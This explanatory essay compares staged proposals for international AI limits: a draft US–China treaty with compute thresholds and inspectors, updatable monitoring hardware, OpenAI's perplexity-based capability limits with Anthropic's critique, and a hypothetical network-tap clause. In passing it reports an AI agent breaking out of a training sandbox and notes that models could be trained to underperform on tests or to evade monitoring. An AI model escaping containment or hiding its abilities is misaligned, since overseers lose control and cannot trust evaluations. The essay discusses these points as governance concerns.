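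### A ban that starts with inspectors

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want to halt work on superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its rules for training depend on the number of operations:

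- Up to 10²², developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report the run in advance and show inspectors the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training.
- For models that already exist, it bans further training of more than 10²³ operations.

The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is low, since developers had trained 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit there to leave a margin for more efficient training methods. In the middle band, either government could block every training run in the other's country. Fear of retaliation would discourage petty refusals, but a serious dispute could stop research that the draft is meant to allow.

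Countries would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared sites under continuous monitoring. At first, inspectors with regular access to the chips would do the monitoring. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

If the treaty's technical body decided that these methods were not good enough, owners would have to switch their chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This gives a country that wants to use its chips a strong reason to help develop better monitoring. In most arms control treaties, a country loses nothing if monitoring stays weak.

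### The largest clusters first

Scher and colleagues propose registering chips in phases. Clusters with more than 10,000 H100s, or equally powerful chips, would be monitored from the first day, since they are the easiest to find and can train a large model the fastest. Smaller clusters would follow over two years.

The table shows how many banned runs a cluster could finish before its deadline if each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an optimistic but possible speed.

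| Cluster size (H100s) | Registration deadline | Time for the largest such cluster to reach 10²⁴ operations | Runs it could finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 1.2 days | About 8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 days | About 8 |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 117 days | About 6 |

The phases therefore leave time for cheating at every size. This matters less at first, because a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations would be no larger than many that already exist. It would matter more if developers had found much better training methods by the second year.

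The draft is also inconsistent about deadlines. Its main text gives countries 120 days to gather all their covered clusters, but its timetable allows two years for the smallest. Honest governments would probably miss the 120-day deadline, which would make deliberate evasion harder to recognise.

### Who could change the terms

An executive council, initially only the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. That body could change thresholds, definitions and verification methods unless either council member vetoed the change. It could therefore make network taps compulsory without a new ratification, and only the two governments on the council could block the decision. Under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, any party can block a new kind of sensor.

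The body's director-general could also change the training limits for 30 days in an emergency. Suppose researchers made an advance as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2. To keep capabilities level, the upper limit would have to fall to

10²⁴ / 7.2 ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations.

The director-general could impose this limit immediately, but it would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The emergency power does not cover verification methods, so monitors might have to enforce the lower limit with the existing methods. The veto also weakens the rule about switching chips off, because the United States could apparently veto a finding by the technical body that monitoring at American sites was inadequate.

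The draft would also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips, to keep the limits from going out of date. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But a researcher can develop an algorithm without leaving much physical evidence, and interviews will miss more as AI does more of the work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

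### Starting with information

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign their draft, so they also sketch a slower, six-stage path as an illustration, not a recommendation. In the first stage, American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, the two countries would exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance. They would not negotiate limits or test ways to verify them until the third. The full agreement would follow, then the safety research needed before anyone builds superintelligence.

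The dialogue and incident channel of 2026 resemble parts of the first two stages. But the path has no dates and no test or decision that moves the parties from one stage to the next. A government that wanted reports but not limits could stay in the second stage indefinitely.

Harack and colleagues sort AI agreements by how well states could verify them, and a staged treaty could follow that order. States could verify today that partners were using pooled resources for a shared project as promised. They could also share knowledge of AI risks or supply chips, if the sender could tolerate some risk of misuse. Rules on computing in data centres, and perhaps a system for detecting AI emergencies, would require better tools. However, the agreements that states can verify today would do little to stop a race. In the meantime, Harack and colleagues recommend research and policy changes that would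 make later verification cheaper and less likely to expose secrets.

The joint US–Chinese paper by Shih and colleagues examines how governments could prepare for verification by turning broad goals into specific claims that others can check through oversight, proofs or infrastructure. A promise to develop AI safely is too vague to verify, but monitors could in principle check a claim that a data centre ran only approved models in March. Writing such claims together would be useful even if no treaty followed, because the US and China have not yet defined a serious AI incident.

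### Installing hardware before agreeing on the rules

Governments could also install monitoring hardware now and decide later what it should enforce. In one version of this idea, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a secure processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The parties could later load rules onto it, such as a limit on the size of a training run. With the hardware already in place, a new agreement could take effect through a software update, which can take minutes, rather than by replacing a country's chips, which takes years.

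The main dispute is over who could issue the updates. If only the chip's designer could, Chinese officials would fear that an American company might load spying software or shut down their data centres. If Washington and Beijing both had to sign each update, either could block a new rule or even an urgent security repair. They could instead give a third party a key and require two of the three signatures for each update. Then neither government could block an update alone, but the third party and one government could impose an update on the other. Both governments would probably find that hard to accept for chips their militaries use.

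The design also affects what happens when the parties disagree. The treaty draft would allow chips that the executive council can disable remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Since the council decides by consensus, a government could protect its own chips by objecting. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. In one, American and Chinese officials could install kill switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters. In another, chips would need regular licences from several countries and would stop working if those countries refused to renew them.

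Licences would make leaving the agreement very damaging for a country. They would also let one government disable another's hospitals, banks and military systems during an unrelated crisis, perhaps over Taiwan. A country that expected this would have good reason to build its own unlicensed chips.

Existing chips are harder to bring into such a system. Scher and colleagues suggest adding location tracking through updates bundled with security patches, so that owners install them. Owners could still refuse, and current chips are probably not secure enough to stop a determined government from removing the tracking.

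### Limits that AI companies would pass one at a time

Companies have begun to discuss staged limits. Stanciuc (2026) reported Pachocki's proposal on November 23, 2026, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

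Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is different from monitoring whether companies keep the agreement. The proposal does not specify a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI did report that in September, when one of its AI agents broke out of a training sandbox, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models as a precaution.

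Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

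A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute threshold, which is that it still catches an equally good model when developers learn to pretrain it with fewer operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee, making a similar point.

In his December 4 response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures and published the company's own loss figures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss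 than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat. A developer could change the training method so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Even without cheating, comparing companies' losses is difficult because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A common limit would need a shared test text, which the testers would have to keep secret so that nobody could train on it.

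A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

An estimate from models that anyone can download suggests how much a limit might still achieve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way under a limit, a year's progress would take about

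1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9 years.

Ivanov doubts that the result would apply so directly. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put much more effort into other methods.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this suggests, because Pachocki wanted to use other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan would track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers but harder for rivals to check. For example, a company could hide a model's ability by training it to do badly on the tests.

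| Proposal | Accepted at the start | Left for later | What starts the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, full draft | Training limits and inspectors | Better monitoring tools | The technical body, unless Washington or Beijing objects |
| Scher and colleagues, six stages | Declarations and reports | Limits and inspections | Not specified |
| Harack and colleagues | Verification research and agreements states can already check | Rules on computing | Several years of serious effort |
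| Shih and colleagues | Research that both countries trust | Specific arrangements | More testing and consultation |
| Updatable hardware | Secure processors | The rules they enforce | Whoever controls the updates |
| OpenAI | A first limit on capability | Higher limits | Adequate safeguards, with no named judge |

### A clause for network taps

None of these proposals combines a deadline for new monitoring tools with a judge that neither side can overrule. The following hypothetical clause includes both. It would require the United States and China to install network taps, which record traffic so that monitors can later check what chips computed.

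| Part | What the parties accept at signature |
|---|---|
| First duties | Declare every data centre with more than 10,000 chips and accept 12 random inspections a year |
| Test | The taps must catch 29 staged violations out of 29, complete 30,000 honest checks without a false alarm, and reveal none of the secrets that testers have planted |
| Judge | Five engineers from other countries |
| Deadlines | A first test within 12 months of entry into force, and taps at every declared site within 12 months of a pass |
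| Fallback | 48 inspections a year for both sides if the taps fail the test, or for one side if it refuses them |

At 95 percent confidence, the 29 successes rule out a catch rate below 90 percent, and the 30,000 honest checks rule out a false-alarm rate above about one in 10,000. Testers could finish the honest checks in three days at 10,000 a day.

The fallback is much too weak. Suppose a country has 40 declared sites and carries out a month-long forbidden run at one of them. With one random inspection a month, the chance that inspectors visit the right site in time is 2.5 percent. With four inspections at different sites, it is 10 percent, and the inspectors might still not recognise what the chips are doing. A government that planned to cheat would readily refuse the taps and accept the extra visits.

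A better fallback would put permanent inspectors and slow cables at every declared site of a party that refused taps. If the party also refused the inspectors or cables, its chips at those sites would have to stay off, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. An honest government that worried about its secrets could still choose inspectors over taps. If the test failed, the parties would need the same protection, so both would have to accept inspectors and slow cables.

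A party could stall by arguing endlessly about how to run the test. The clause should therefore include a default procedure and count the deadline from entry into force, so that the fallback begins automatically if no test takes place. A site without taps by the deadline should count as a refusal, whatever excuse the owner gives. Even with these rules, the full schedule takes two years. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a cluster could by then do work that would have required one 36 times as large at signature. Over a six-month delay, the factor would be about 2.4.

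The clause could be useless if neither country trusts the judges. To choose the five engineers, the countries could draw up a list of 15 names and each remove five. The numerical test would also leave the judges less to decide. If the judges still could not reach a decision within 30 days, the fallback would apply to both countries. But a country with few declared sites might cause a deadlock on purpose, because the fallback would require its rival to admit many more inspectors.

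Even trusted judges can assess the taps only against the attacks they see. A government that wanted to cheat later could hide its best method of evading the taps, let the taps pass the test, and use that method once they were installed. Independent attackers competing for a large prize might find the same weakness first.

**A technology that becomes obsolete** needs a different remedy. The clause should require any method that passes the test, rather than a particular device, and each pass should expire after a year. If the chosen method has an 80 percent chance of passing each new test, the chance that it passes three in a row is

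0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

The parties should therefore expect to use the fallback at some point and choose one they can live with.

The 10,000-chip cutoff could also become outdated even if the taps kept working. If developers learned to train dangerous models on 1,000 chips, they could do so in buildings without taps. Caputo (2025) gave an early warning of this kind in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, arguing that laws relied on larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to other ways of improving models. The technical body would need the power to lower the cutoff quickly, and the treaty would have to provide enough inspectors for the extra sites.

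### Does a weak first phase bind only the honest?

Critics can argue that a staged start gives a dishonest country time to hide its chips while an honest one declares its data centres and obeys the limits. Scher and colleagues concede that registering chips in stages might give states more opportunities to hide them. They also estimate that smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100 chips into China by late 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 of them in one place could reach the 10²⁴ limit in less than three hours. The burden could also fall unevenly, since employees and journalists are more likely to expose a secret project in a country with a free press.

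This argument is strong against strict limits without strong monitoring, but weaker against a first phase that requires only declarations, notice of large training runs and joint testing. A country that lied in that phase would gain some secrecy, but its honest rival would still be developing AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's six-stage path follows this logic by leaving training limits until the parties have begun to test verification.

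Declarations also make some kinds of cheating easier to expose. A government that has signed no agreement can build a secret data centre without breaking a promise, but once it has submitted a list of its sites, one satellite image or sales record can show that the list is false. Exposure helps only if other governments are willing to respond.

Dishonest parties could also hide chips if an agreement were delayed until better verification tools existed. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist yet. They thought states might build them as they recognised the military value of AI. Chips will also spread to more places. An early count would give inspectors a baseline before these changes, even if it missed some chips.

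A first phase could include modest limits if each party had the right to suspend them when the other missed a verification deadline. Suspension would cap the honest party's losses but would not erase the lead a cheater had already gained. The parties would therefore have to keep the first limits loose enough that a year or two of cheating could not decide the race, and limits that loose would slow AI very little.
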